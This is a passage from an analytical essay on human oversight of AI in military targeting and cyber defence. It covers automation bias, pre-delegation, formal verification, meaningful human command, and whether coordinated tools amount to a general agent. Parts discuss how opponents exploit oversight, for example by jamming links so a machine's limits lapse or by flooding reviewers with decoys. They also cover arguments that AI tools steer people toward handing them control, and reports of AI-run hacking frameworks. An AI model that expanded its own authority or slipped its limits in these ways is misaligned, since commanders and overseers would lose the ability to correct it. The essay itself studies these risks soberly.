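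The reason that officer gave doesn't fit the theory, though. Hill and Gerras expect people to change settings to reduce the flow of targets, but this officer increased it because the number of attacks had fallen.

The pressure didn't come from the enemy's speed either. According to the investigation, the army often waited for a marked man to go home and bombed the house at night, so hours could pass between marking and striking. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 people working eight hours a day for a month. Ten minutes may be far too short for a decision to kill someone, but an army at war could assign 26 people to the review. The officers described commanders who kept demanding more targets, which was a demand the commanders could change.

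A 20-second review is so short because the reviewer checks almost nothing, and automating it would also save little time. If the strike follows six hours later, removing the review shortens the cycle by about 0.1 percent.

### Deference without a rush

Controlled experiments show that people defer to machines even outside combat, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

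Experts also defer to automated advice when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent among the most experienced readers, and from about 80 percent to about 20 percent among the least experienced.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment with a more military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Better training might therefore reduce deference, but the results may not apply to a targeting cell because the participants were members of the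 public answering a survey.

Agents make the reviewer's job harder because they produce a long chain of actions instead of one answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise agents. Users who have to approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Over time, supervisors also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes, because the agent does the work that kept those skills fresh.

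This evidence is mostly civilian, and the paper argues for a position, so it doesn't show how often military approval fails. But it weakens one part of Hill and Gerras's account and strengthens another. Deference can occur without a bottleneck, because a reviewer with plenty of time may also stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. More staff would then shorten the queue without making the reviews much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. Most of these remedies take time, which a force under pressure may not have.

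### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 children, and other counts exceed 170. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found American forces responsible.

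The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as part of one. Its walls, separate entrances and playground had been visible in satellite images for years. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), one analyst raised doubts as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the school as a target.

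Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. In September, Bloomberg cited officials familiar with the unreleased Pentagon investigation and listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. These accounts can be reconciled, since people left the record wrong and a fast process then gave others less opportunity to notice.

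The timing makes it hard to blame the strike on the enemy's speed. The campaign began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, and Just Security puts the strike on the school between about 10:00 and 10:45. The building was therefore almost certainly on a target list before the war started. The United States chose the starting date, and the school was a fixed target. Planners had years to correct the record and, if necessary, could have waited until the second day to strike that building.

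An AI coordinator working from the same database would have had the same wrong label. But software could have compared the label with recent images or a public map and flagged the mismatch for a person. Some targeting experts now want such checks, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and US Central Command has reportedly begun using more AI to verify its intelligence. In this case, better AI could support human approval instead of replacing it.

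### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The main opposing argument is that AI makes people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement should become more valuable because they are used together with prediction, just as cheaper cars raise the demand for roads. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether an object is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable in order to destroy the tank.

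Goldfarb and Lindsay think automation works where the data are good and people can state clearly in advance what they want. Where the data are good but the goals are hard to specify, they think people and machines should work together. Where the goals are clear but the data are poor, they warn of premature automation. The strike on Minab partly fits this last case, because the label was clear but wrong.

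Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further and doubts that AI can safely handle even routine tasks in fast, complicated combat. Johnson argues that war is too unpredictable, and that past data are a poor guide to an enemy who changes the rules. DASH-3 is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because the best software handled deliberately unfamiliar problems better than the people did. But the organisers supplied the goals and the weapons data, and nobody was trying to deceive the software. The experiment also didn't test Johnson's harder examples, such as deciding when to stop escalating or how many soldiers' lives a war is worth.

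Johnson also points out that people defer to machines more readily as situations become more stressful and rushed. This complicates the case for human judgement, which may be weakest when it matters most. Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument needs a similar qualification, because judgement can be extremely valuable and still go unused when there is no time for it.

Some arithmetic helps separate the cases. Suppose a share *e* of a machine's recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of those. While the review goes on, there is a chance *d* of losing a good target. If acting on a wrong recommendation does harm *H*, and missing a good target costs *V*, then review is worthwhile when

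*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *d* × *V*

The table shows how many times worse a wrong strike must be than a missed target for review to be worthwhile. It assumes that 3 percent of recommendations are wrong, the share of the best software's plans that were unworkable in DASH-3.

| Chance of losing the target during review | Careful review, which catches half the errors | Skimming, which catches one error in twenty |
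|---|---|---|
| None | Always pays | Always pays |
| 1 percent | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 10 percent | 6.5 | 65 |
| 100 percent | 65 | 650 |

A building that will still be there tomorrow belongs in the top row, so there is almost no case for skipping its review. An incoming missile belongs in the bottom row if the review would take longer than its flight, and few people would accept a 65 to 1 threshold when the missed target is a missile about to hit a ship. A vehicle that may drive off falls somewhere in between. The formula leaves out good targets that a reviewer wrongly rejects, and the harm from killing civilians isn't really a number that can be divided by the value of a target. The formula does show that the same approval step can be essential for one target and useless for another.

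More accurate prediction makes it less worthwhile to check any single recommendation, which complicates the claim that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier. If 52 percent of recommendations were wrong, as with the human plans in DASH-3, a careful review that carried a 10 percent risk of losing the target would be worthwhile once a wrong strike was 0.2 times as bad as a missed one. With better software, a wrong strike would have to be 6.5 times as bad as a missed one before review was worthwhile.

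But it makes the judgements behind the recommendations more important, because the software applies them thousands of times. In DASH-2, the commander's intent helped rank 6,000 solutions. With Lavender, how suspicious someone had to look to be marked determined how many thousands of people were on the list. People can make these choices days before the shooting starts and spend hours on them. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore holds up better under time pressure when people use their judgement early, through pre-delegation, than when they save it for the final approval.

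Judgements made in advance can't cover situations nobody foresaw. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and they had been trained to trust the machine's classification, which was wrong. A rule written beforehand would have helped only if its author had imagined a friendly jet that looked like a missile. Removing the crew wouldn't have helped, because the machine had already misclassified the jet.

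## Choosing what to hand over: ways to gain speed without a general coordinator

A military or a security agency can decide, one action at a time, what its software may do without asking. The 2026 article in The Cipher Brief argues for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, contained effects from uncontained ones, and narrow consequences from broad ones, because a blanket policy of keeping a human in the loop treats them all alike. It doesn't propose any rules itself, but four questions cover most of the ground:

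1. How long is the time budget?
2. Can someone undo the action, and its consequences too?
3. Can it harm systems or people outside one's own control?
4. Did anyone foresee the situation well enough to write down what to do?

The answers give rough values for the earlier formula for when a target is worth reviewing. The time budget largely determines the chance of losing something by waiting. Reversibility and harm to outsiders determine how bad a wrong action is. Foresight affects how often the machine will be wrong, since software tends to do worst in situations that nobody tested.

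If there is time for a person to decide, a person should, unless the actions are so numerous and minor that reviewing them would be a waste. If there isn't time, and the action is reversible and affects only the defender's own systems, software can act and a person can check afterwards. Software can even improvise in these cases, because its mistakes do little lasting harm. If the action is irreversible or could hurt outsiders, software should take it only under conditions that somebody has written in advance.

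The remaining actions are urgent, dangerous and unforeseen. Only these require general judgement at machine speed, so the fourth premise is strongest here. But mistakes in these cases also do the most harm, and nobody has been able to test the machine on them. A defender will usually do better to look for a milder action that gains time, and will sometimes have to accept a loss.

### Four cases

| Action | Time budget | Reversible? | Harm to outsiders? | Foreseen? | Who decides |
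|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | Minutes, sometimes seconds | Yes | No | Yes | Software, with a later check |
| Cut a hospital's network link | Minutes to an hour | The link is, harm to patients isn't | Yes, patients | Mostly | The hospital's duty manager, or software within limits the hospital set |
| Disable a server in a third country | Hours, once the defender blocks its traffic | Often not | Yes, the owner and other users | No | A person with legal and diplomatic authority |
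| Jam a band that civilian aircraft also use | Seconds to minutes | The signal is, an accident isn't | Yes, aircraft | Yes | Software, within limits agreed with the aviation authority |

The laptop and the hospital can face the same intruder and the same deadline, and a technician can quickly restore either connection. But if an ambulance has already driven to another hospital 40 minutes further away, restoring the link doesn't undo the delay for the patient. Leaving the link up is dangerous too, because ransomware could stop the hospital's systems for weeks. The best choice depends on how the hospital has prepared. The hospital could let software cut off office email at any time but require the duty manager's agreement before it cuts the link to the laboratory. If staff have practised working on paper, the hospital can safely let the software do more without approval.

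Stopping an attack from a foreign server is urgent, but the defender can do it by blocking the server's traffic at its own border instead of destroying the server. Blocking takes seconds and is easy to reverse. Attackers often work through rented or hijacked machines, so the server may belong to a university that knows nothing about the attack. An attacker could evade the block by switching to another server, but that would also work if the defender had destroyed the first one.

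Jamming satellite navigation to stop a drone raid could cause the worst accident of the four. Even so, software can have more authority over jamming than over the server, because jamming can be planned in advance. Flight routes, frequencies and terrain are known months ahead, while the server's owner is unknown until the attack begins. The military and the aviation authority can agree on the power, direction, area and hours of jamming, and warn pilots. A narrow controller can then choose signals within those limits.

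### Permission in advance, and how an enemy uses it

A useful pre-delegation specifies the action, the conditions that trigger it, the area where it applies, how often software may take it without further approval, and the date when the permission expires. For example, a security team might let software isolate up to fifty laptops an hour outside the control room for the next three months. The main drawback is that people have to judge cases they haven't seen. Someone also has to keep the permission up to date, or it will stay in force after the conditions it was written for have changed.

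An opponent who learns about the limit of fifty can make fifty healthy laptops look infected, use up the hour's allowance and then start the real intrusion. Raising the limit to 5,000 would defeat that trick but let the same opponent switch off 5,000 laptops, so no single limit is safe against both attacks. The team can keep the limit secret, vary it, and reserve part of the allowance for a person to release.

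A fixed playbook is fast, cheap to run and easy to test. But it needs constant upkeep, and an opponent can probe it and practice beating it.

The opponent may even want to trigger the response. Suppose an organisation with 10,000 employees locks an account for half an hour after five wrong passwords. An attacker who has the usernames can lock everyone out with 50,000 wrong guesses, which takes 50 seconds at a thousand guesses a second. After that, 28 guesses a second are enough to keep everyone out. The attacker doesn't need a correct password, because the defender's own rule denies employees access.

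Defenders can counter this by slowing down repeated password guesses instead of locking the account, or by letting the employee keep logging in from their usual computer. Software that blocks hostile internet addresses needs a list of addresses it must never block. Otherwise, an attacker who can forge a supplier's address can get the supplier cut off. But attackers can also use each exception to avoid being blocked.

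A general AI coordinator might detect that 10,000 account lockouts in the same minute were caused by an attack, not by forgotten passwords. A one-line rule that pauses lockouts when too many happen at once could also stop the mass lockout, but somebody would have to think of it before the first attack.

### Joining narrow systems without putting one in charge

Engineers can connect narrow controllers with fixed rules, deciding beforehand which messages the controllers exchange and what each receiver may do with them. In the L3Harris test, for example, one system reported a threat and another routed drones around it.

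The work grows quickly with the number of controllers, since five have 10 possible pairings and twenty have 190. A common data format saves engineers from writing 190 translators, but they still have to decide how the systems should affect each other. An opponent can exploit those links by giving one controller a false input that causes another to do harm. For example, a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar could divert drones onto a route covered by guns.

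Controllers can also trigger harmful reactions in each other without an enemy. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices soon recovered. Military engineers could build similar pauses into the links between controllers, though an enemy would then try to trigger one at a bad moment.

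Giving each system authority over only one domain limits what it can do. The system defending the network can isolate computers but has no credentials for the jammers, and the jamming system has no access to the network. Only a person can order both to act, so combined operations are slower and may miss some opportunities, unless planners have prepared the combination in advance.

The opponent's best reply is to attack across the boundary between domains. If jamming and a network intrusion begin together, each team may see only a minor problem, even though together they are the start of an offensive. Shared warnings help, and a system can send them to every team without having the authority to command another domain's weapons.

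### Acting first and reviewing later

When an action is reversible, software can take it immediately and a person can confirm or undo it afterward. Project Griffin's undo function works this way. The reviewer does the same work at the same pace as before, but the delay burdens different people.

Suppose software flags 200 laptops a day as infected, a reviewer reaches each one after half an hour, and 5 percent of the flags are wrong. If the reviewer has to approve each isolation first, 190 infected laptops stay connected for half an hour, which gives intruders a combined 95 hours of access a day. If the software isolates the laptops immediately and the reviewer checks them afterward, ten employees lose half an hour each, or five hours in total.

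Many security teams' alarms are far less accurate than that. If 95 percent of the flags were wrong, waiting for approval would give intruders five hours of access a day, while acting first would make employees lose 95 hours of work. Acting first would be worthwhile only if an hour of intruder access did more than 19 times as much harm as an hour without a laptop. That may well be true on a defence ministry's network but probably isn't in a school library.

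An opponent can attack the undo function, as ransomware groups do when they delete backups before encrypting anything. Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible result, for example if an enemy causes the software to isolate the laptops of an entire planning staff on the morning of an operation.

### More people

More reviewers working in parallel can shorten a queue if enough qualified people exist. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a queue with too few qualified reviewers. In six months, the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software, and people checked about 6,000 of them. At that rate, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing new.

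Fixing bugs causes delays as well as checking them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives earlier figures from the same effort. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and confirmed 91 percent. The maintainers of the affected software had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had gone in. The number is surely low partly because some reports were recent. Still, hiring many more reviewers would mainly have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

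A state in a hurry may also hire reviewers who can't do the job. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft arrangement in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them, often without understanding them. An opponent can exploit such reviewers by making a harmful change look routine, and can overwhelm even good ones with decoys.

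### Making speed matter less

A state can also arrange its systems so that a slow response does less damage. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article, argues that the US military took Boyd's decision cycle as a reason to automate nearly everything and became fragile as a result. An attacker who corrupts networked software can affect every unit that uses it, whereas a soldier who changes sides does local damage. The article recommends keeping older stand-alone equipment and training people to navigate, communicate and fight without computers. It acknowledges that this may cost more, and that automation is worth the risk where speed is critical. Its claim that human thinking is "unhackable" is less convincing, because people can also be deceived.

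Network segmentation helps against most intruders but not the fastest. It divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, so an intruder has to break through several barriers instead of one. The average intruder in CrowdStrike's data took 29 minutes to move from one machine to the next. If four such moves stood between the intruder and anything valuable, the defender would have nearly two hours, which is enough time for the analyst with the 31-minute response. An intruder who matched CrowdStrike's quickest case every time would make the four moves in less than two minutes.

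Separating networks also makes the defender's own actions less drastic. When criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline for about five days to contain the threat. Better-separated networks let a defender cut off the offices and leave the pumps running. Separation is inconvenient day to day, which tempts staff to open permanent shortcuts between the parts. An opponent looks for those shortcuts, or for a system that reaches every part, such as the login server.

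Offline backups reduce what an attacker can destroy, though they don't slow the attacker down. Restoring everything can take days, any work done since the last copy is lost, and an organisation that has never practised restoring may find that its copies don't work. An opponent can also steal the data instead of destroying it, or wait for older copies to be deleted. The median intruder in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days, so an organisation that keeps copies for only a week may have none from before the break-in.

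Dispersal means spreading valuable things out so that one successful attack destroys only a few of them. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed government data to move to commercial cloud services, and copies went to data centres elsewhere in Europe. One of Russia's early missile strikes targeted a government data centre. Because it had copies abroad, Ukraine didn't have to stop every missile to keep its records. But dispersed sites need more guards, supplies and communication links, and an enemy can jam the links. If every site runs the same software, a single flaw can still disable them all.

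### Software with a proof

The most ambitious way to avoid a race with attackers is to remove the flaws they would exploit. Patching removes one flaw at a time and often leaves similar ones in place. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, gives the example of a Linux function that reads data from video cameras. The function had a memory flaw with a 2008 catalogue number. Attackers used another flaw of the same class, with a 2024 number, to unlock phones. The company set out to rewrite the function in a safer programming language and prove that the new version had no flaws of that class.

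Producing such a proof is called formal verification. The proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Until recently, these proofs took experts years to write. Language models have made writing them much less work. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the models don't have to be reliable, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

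Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started with fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries. Each test is a small program that feeds data into part of a library and checks whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about the compiled programs and proved them.

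EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 tests, the program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or about 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that ordinary fuzzing had missed.

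If software had fewer flaws, defenders would need fewer fast responses, and an attacker who watches for patches, as exploit_agent did, would find fewer flaws to exploit. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may therefore stop depending on the race to patch. Galois sells formal verification, but the reasoning is sound for properties that someone has proved.

Those properties are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time, contains all its own code, and runs on a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and servers use other chips, and compiling the same library for them produces a different program, which the proof doesn't cover. A week later, however, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented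 a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86, the most common type of server chip.

A faster prover won't help people choose the right property to prove. A program can be proven never to crash and still show one patient another patient's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs like this rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A proof of memory safety also wouldn't rule out a deliberate backdoor, such as the one discovered in 2024 that a trusted maintainer had hidden in the compression library liblzma. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

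People also have to trust the mathematical model of the computer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that a mistake in the model of the chip or of Linux could undermine a valid proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified a small operating system and found 11 bugs in it. The project also turned up the kind of mistake Keles describes, a bug in the standard model of the RISC-V chip. The resulting proof shows that the system won't crash, but it doesn't show that programs will keep making progress or that one program can't read another's data.

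An opponent can respond to formally verified software by attacking whatever remains unverified. The agents in the Swiss cases tried default passwords, which a proof of memory safety would not stop. Owners also have to install the verified version, and every later change needs a new proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small, widely used programs and pairing verification with measures that cover larger systems sooner. Segmentation and backups are two such measures, and they also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has thought to rule out.

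### Meaningful human command

None of these methods settles what people should do when they can't approve each act. Diplomats and lawyers have long asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons, which usually means that a person understands what the system is doing and can step in. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command, where a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine chooses how to carry out the mission.

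The model is mission command, which many Western armies already practise with human subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues argue for extending it to machines mainly because constant supervision gives up the speed that autonomy offers and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command, so a person remains answerable for what the machine does.

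In their fictional example, a commander has to get an unconscious soldier to a field hospital and gives the job to a driverless vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to message the commander, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

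Most officers would forgive a human driver for that, and it may have saved the soldier's life. But the limit stopped applying when the link failed. If losing contact gives a machine more freedom, an enemy can loosen the commander's limits by jamming the link. The commander also approved the detour only after the vehicle had started it, and by then could do little except agree.

The commander could have avoided this by deciding beforehand what the vehicle should do if it lost contact. For a rescue, "use your judgement and keep going" is a reasonable instruction. For an armed vehicle looking for targets, the instruction should usually be to hold fire. The paper traces the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 proposal by Devitt, under which people would write such directives in advance, much as patients do for their future medical care. Devitt's proposal is close to pre-delegation, but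 Hepworth and colleagues leave more to the machine's interpretation of the commander's intent.

Intent alone would be a poor guide in the server case. A machine told to "stop the attack" could reasonably decide to disable a server in a neutral country without human approval, though that decision needed it most. A commander who wants to keep that decision has to forbid the action or withhold the credentials. Separate authority can also weaken, because Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines.

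Software verification offers an example of command by intent in which the limits hold. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that built proofs over 1,595 working sessions. People kept authority over what the agents had to prove but didn't need to approve each step, because a proof checker examined the results. No such checker exists for "maintain concealment" or "avoid unnecessary harm", but software can enforce simpler limits, such as a boundary on a map, a maximum number of shots or a time when the weapon switches off.

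Meaningful human command therefore preserves control to the extent that the machine can't relax its own limits and someone has decided what happens when contact is lost. Beyond that, the term mostly makes a loss of control sound more reassuring. Such command can still be better than the approval it replaces, because a commander who spends an hour setting limits that hold has more influence than a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target. The Cipher Brief article argues that if the person at the screen can't really check the machine, more of the blame belongs to those who built it, tested it and set its authority.

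The proposal also requires much more capable machines than pre-delegation does. Hepworth and colleagues say greater autonomy is necessary, because a robot that can perform only a few actions in narrow circumstances can't interpret a commander's intent or plan a mission around it. Aegis can follow firing rules without understanding why the commander chose them. But a vehicle told to save a soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay has to work out which matters most when it can't do all three.

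## How to tell whether a coordinated set of tools has become a general agent

The driverless vehicle that weighed a soldier's life against staying hidden did something no fixed rule could do, but it could only drive. A general agent would also have to pursue many other kinds of goals. Writers on AI risk were arguing about whether tools would become agents long before any military tried to build an AI coordinator.

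### Why tools might turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea of Tool AI, said that a tool and an agent differ by a single step. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool such as Google Maps then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Gwern Branwen quotes this account in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argues that people will keep letting tools carry out actions themselves, partly for economic reasons and partly because doing so makes the systems more intelligent.

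The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law and gives the example of a stock-trading program slowed down by its human overseer. Human overseers also cost money and make mistakes. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough people to oversee its drones. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, because the programs had become better than the people checking them.

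Branwen considers the argument about intelligence more important. A system that can choose what to learn from, how long to think and what to look up should beat one that can't. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, which is hard to justify for a war that hasn't happened yet.

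Many of Branwen's examples are choices a program makes within its own calculations, such as a translation program giving more weight to the most relevant words. Almost every language model now does this, and a model that does it and then waits for instructions is still a tool. Choosing what to observe in the outside world is closer to action. A coordinator that can request a report from any ship or aircraft will build a better picture than one with a fixed feed, but a submarine that answers may give away its position. Neither kind of choice requires authority to fire, so the argument is much stronger for letting a system direct its own calculations and sensors than for letting it direct weapons.

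Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, makes a shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing they own, so for almost any goal the best plan is to put the AI in charge of achieving it. The plan could do this indirectly, through a complicated scheme or by leading people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

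A critic in the comments below the post objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop will stop. Those who replied pointed out that stopping doesn't limit what the plan contains, but they also accepted that the argument works in a toy case and may not carry over to real systems.

Whether a planning tool could recommend a larger role for itself depends on how it searches for plans. The weapon-matching software in DASH-2 couldn't recommend itself because it chose from a list of weapons that didn't include it. A general language model isn't limited to such a list. If asked how a headquarters could plan faster, it might well suggest that the staff let it issue orders directly, and a tired staff might agree. That advice wouldn't require a secret ambition, since a management consultant might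 suggest the same thing. The commander could still reject it.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to become capable of almost everything but denies that this requires a general agent. His building block is the service, which Sotala (2020) defines as a system that does a limited job with limited resources in limited time. A system that writes a software repair in thirty seconds is a service, but one that keeps intruders out is not, because its job never ends.

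Broad ability then comes from having many services, including some that develop new ones. Drexler wrote in his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that the "C" for comprehensive plays the same role as the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

In engineering design, one component might talk with the client, another might turn the client's wishes into a technical specification, and others might propose, simulate and score designs. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. People say what they want at the start and decide at the end what to build. Planning stays separate from action, much as it did in the Air Force's MASH experiment.

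Drexler also suggests a way to keep a tool from steering people into following its advice. Developers can score the advice by what would happen if people took it, and ignore how likely they are to take it. This scoring doesn't reward a planner for making a plan sound better than it is. Drexler admits that competition could undo this, because advice that appeals to buyers sells better than advice that is good for them.

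Drexler concedes to Branwen that competition will favour giving machines control of fast tactical actions such as guiding missiles. But he argues that strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can offer people excellent options instead of deciding for them. US nuclear strategy, for example, allows for an extremely fast response, yet people have spent decades planning and revising it.

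That division leaves out the level in between, where a headquarters may reassign aircraft every few minutes during a campaign that lasts for months. Those choices matter too much to treat like missile guidance, and there are too many for senior leaders to make. The coordinator in the speed argument would work at this level.

Only Branwen's point about approval delays depends on a race. His points about cost, quality and learning, like Armstrong's argument, would also apply to a ministry planning next year's road repairs. If Branwen and Armstrong are right, tools will turn into agents in peacetime too, and fast conflict is one pressure among several. If Drexler is right, states will hand over mostly tactical actions to AI, even in fast conflict.

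### Six questions about the coordinator

Any test for a general agent has to examine the coordinator, because inspecting the tools one by one reveals little about whether they add up to an agent. The GTG-1002 framework broke each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic separately analyzed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could place every one in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI system running a whole attack, the feature that distinguished the most dangerous attackers.

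1. Does it set its own subgoals? A network defence system does so if someone tells it to keep intruders out and it decides by itself to start by finding forgotten servers.
2. Does it choose freely among its tools? A script that always runs the repair tool after the diagnosis tool doesn't.
3. Does it keep state over days? Something it found on Monday has to be able to change what it does on Thursday. A log that only people read doesn't count.
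4. Does it act without approval? Drafting an order doesn't count, but sending it does.
5. Does it handle situations nobody scripted?
6. Can it take on new kinds of goals without redesign? Defending a second network is the same kind of goal, while supplying an army is a new one.

Questions 1 to 4 measure agency, and questions 5 and 6 measure generality. None of them measures how well the system performs, so a coordinator that comes up with a bad plan for every unexpected situation still gets a yes on question 5.

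*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of a military coordinator to test. The paper was written after the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In the paper's general design, an officer gives the system an aim through an interface that also lets the officer override the system. An AI model interprets the situation and selects actions. An orchestrator breaks the work into tasks and hands some of them to subagents, which may be further copies of the system. The system's memory carries over from one shift to the next, and its tools can include sensors and other command systems.

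In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system receives a campaign objective and has separate subagents work out supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. It combines their answers into courses of action and revises them when the enemy moves or the weather changes, without waiting for instructions. In another, a system passes guidance between the strategic, operational and tactical levels and shifts resources among them by itself. Richard and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations, not as descriptions of systems in service.

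The table applies the six questions to that design and to five systems from earlier sections.

| System | Sets subgoals | Chooses tools freely | Keeps state over days | Acts without approval | Handles the unscripted | Takes on new kinds of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed security playbook | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive jammer | No | No | Unknown | Yes, once switched on | New signals only | No |
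| Course-of-action generator | No | No | Unknown | No | Yes, within planning | Unknown |
| GTG-1002 framework | Yes, between approvals | Yes, among those connected | Yes | Partly | Yes, within hacking | Unknown |
| exploit_agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | New flaws only | Unknown |
| Military command coordinator (design only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, by design | Partly, within command |

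Some of these answers are judgement calls. A course-of-action generator writes subgoals for aircrews, but the software does one job and stops. GTG-1002 gets a clear yes for keeping state because Claude could resume work on a target days later and kept a separate record for each target. The command design gets "partly" for acting without approval because it only makes recommendations in some scenarios but changes resource assignments by itself in others.

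The row for exploit_agent has the most gaps. Otto describes several agents and language models working in a chain. The agents may have chosen each step, or a programmer may have fixed the order and left the models to fill in the details. Investigators also found ready-made scripts, so at least part of the operation was scripted. The scripts were for exploring networks, guessing passwords, installing webshells (which give an attacker remote control of a web server) and erasing the webshells of rival hackers.

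Removing people from a process doesn't by itself make the software better at choosing. So exploit_agent, which ran without a person at any stage, may have had less agency than GTG-1002, which needed approval at three points.

The answers can also change after a system enters service. The command design can gain new data sources, tools and subagents after testers approve it, and its memory changes what it does while the software version stays the same. Richard and colleagues point out that militaries usually retest a system only when someone declares a change. A coordinator could therefore move from "partly" to "yes" in the last column without anyone redesigning it or noticing.

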